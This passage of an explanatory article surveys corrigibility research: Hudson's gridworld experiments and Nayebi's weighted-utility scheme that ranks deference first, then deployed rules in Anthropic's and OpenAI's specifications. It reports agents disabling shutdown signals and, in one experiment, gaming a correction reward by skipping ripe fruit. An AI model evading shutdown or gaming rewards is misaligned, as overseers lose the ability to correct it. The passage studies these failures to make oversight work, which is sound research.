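Hudson tested the idea on simulated agents moving around small grids. In one experiment, an agent could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals on its way to a target, but was meant to disable only the illegitimate ones. Agents trained with his method usually did this, while those trained in other ways almost never did. In the other experiment, picking certain unripe fruit triggered a change of goal. A large reward for being corrected worked nearly as well as Hudson's method, but agents trained with it sometimes ignored ripe fruit to trigger a correction. He hasn't shown that language models can learn such goals.

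An assistant might also pass its work to other agents. If Ana's assistant uses a separate program to find hotels, correcting the assistant may not correct the program. Hudson extends the method by letting an assistant reject corrections to every agent it creates, then scoring and rewarding the assistant in the same way. This requires a clear definition of when an assistant has created another agent, which he leaves for later work.

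### Putting deference first

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), gives an assistant five separate scores and ranks them by importance. The highest is for deference, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and doing the task well. The assistant maximises a weighted sum:

> U = α1·U1 + α2·U2 + α3·U3 + α4·U4 + α5·U5

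For deference to win every conflict, α1 has to be large enough. An assistant scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so acting costs it 2α1. In return, it could gain at most 2α3 from the truthfulness score, α4 from caution and 2Bα5 from the task, where B is the largest value the task can have. Half of that total gives one of Nayebi's conditions:

> α1 > α3 + ½α4 + Bα5

For example, suppose the task has a weight of 1 and can be worth up to 10, and truthfulness and caution have weights of 22 and 21. The weight on deference must then be more than 42.5. Similar conditions stop the task from outweighing truthfulness or caution.

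Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, an assistant's best policy is to wait for approval whenever it can. This holds however much the assistant knows and however often the person makes mistakes. The policy therefore avoids the problem Garber and colleagues found, in which giving a person more information can make an assistant less willing to defer. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to longer interactions and to agents the assistant creates.

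With this protection, the assistant saves Ana much less attention, because it always waits. Waiting also doesn't guarantee that she benefits. Nayebi shows that an assistant can meet the conditions for corrigibility while making its user worse off on average. He rules this out by assuming that the person always refuses an action when their evidence suggests that not acting would be better, and that switching the assistant off does no harm on average. The first assumption fails for people who approve requests without reading them. Waiting may also do harm if Ana can't be reached.

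A developer could require approval only for certain actions, such as payments above a limit or messages containing medical information, and let the assistant use its stored model for the rest. The user or the developer should choose which actions need approval, because the assistant could leave out those it was wrongly confident about.

The proofs also assume that the developer can define and learn each score accurately. Nayebi shows that when errors in the scores or in planning are small, the chance of failure stays within a limit that grows in proportion to those errors. The guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that someone has altered. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever stop accepting correction, although checks are possible over a fixed number of steps.

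### Rules for deployed assistants

Developers of deployed assistants rely heavily on training models to follow written principles. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should consider the goal behind a request and the user's unstated standards, while respecting decisions that are the user's to make. If Ana asks for a direct flight to a wedding, Claude can infer that she needs to arrive before the ceremony, but it shouldn't substitute a flight it thinks she ought to prefer.

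Under the constitution, Claude should avoid unnecessary waiting on long tasks, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that people can reverse. It should take particular care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to the rule for asking, but without the numbers. The constitution also gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. But Claude weighs the constitution's priorities using overall judgment, so there is no guarantee like Nayebi's, and Claude may object or refuse to take part.

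The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more explicit about old instructions. Under it, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one of equal authority. The assistant also shouldn't adopt goals beyond those its instructions imply, including self-preservation. For agents that act on their own, the Model Spec calls for an agreed scope that covers what they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when they should pause for approval. Ana's scope might allow her assistant to hold any fare and pay up to $300, but require it to ask before booking a trip that involves changing planes.

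Written rules show what a developer wants a model to do, but testing is needed to find out whether the model does it. VitaBench 2.0 tested whether models ask for missing information, and the goal-drift experiments tested whether they follow edited instructions. Some Claude models did poorly on each. Neither test was designed to measure compliance with these documents, and both used models that their developers have since replaced.
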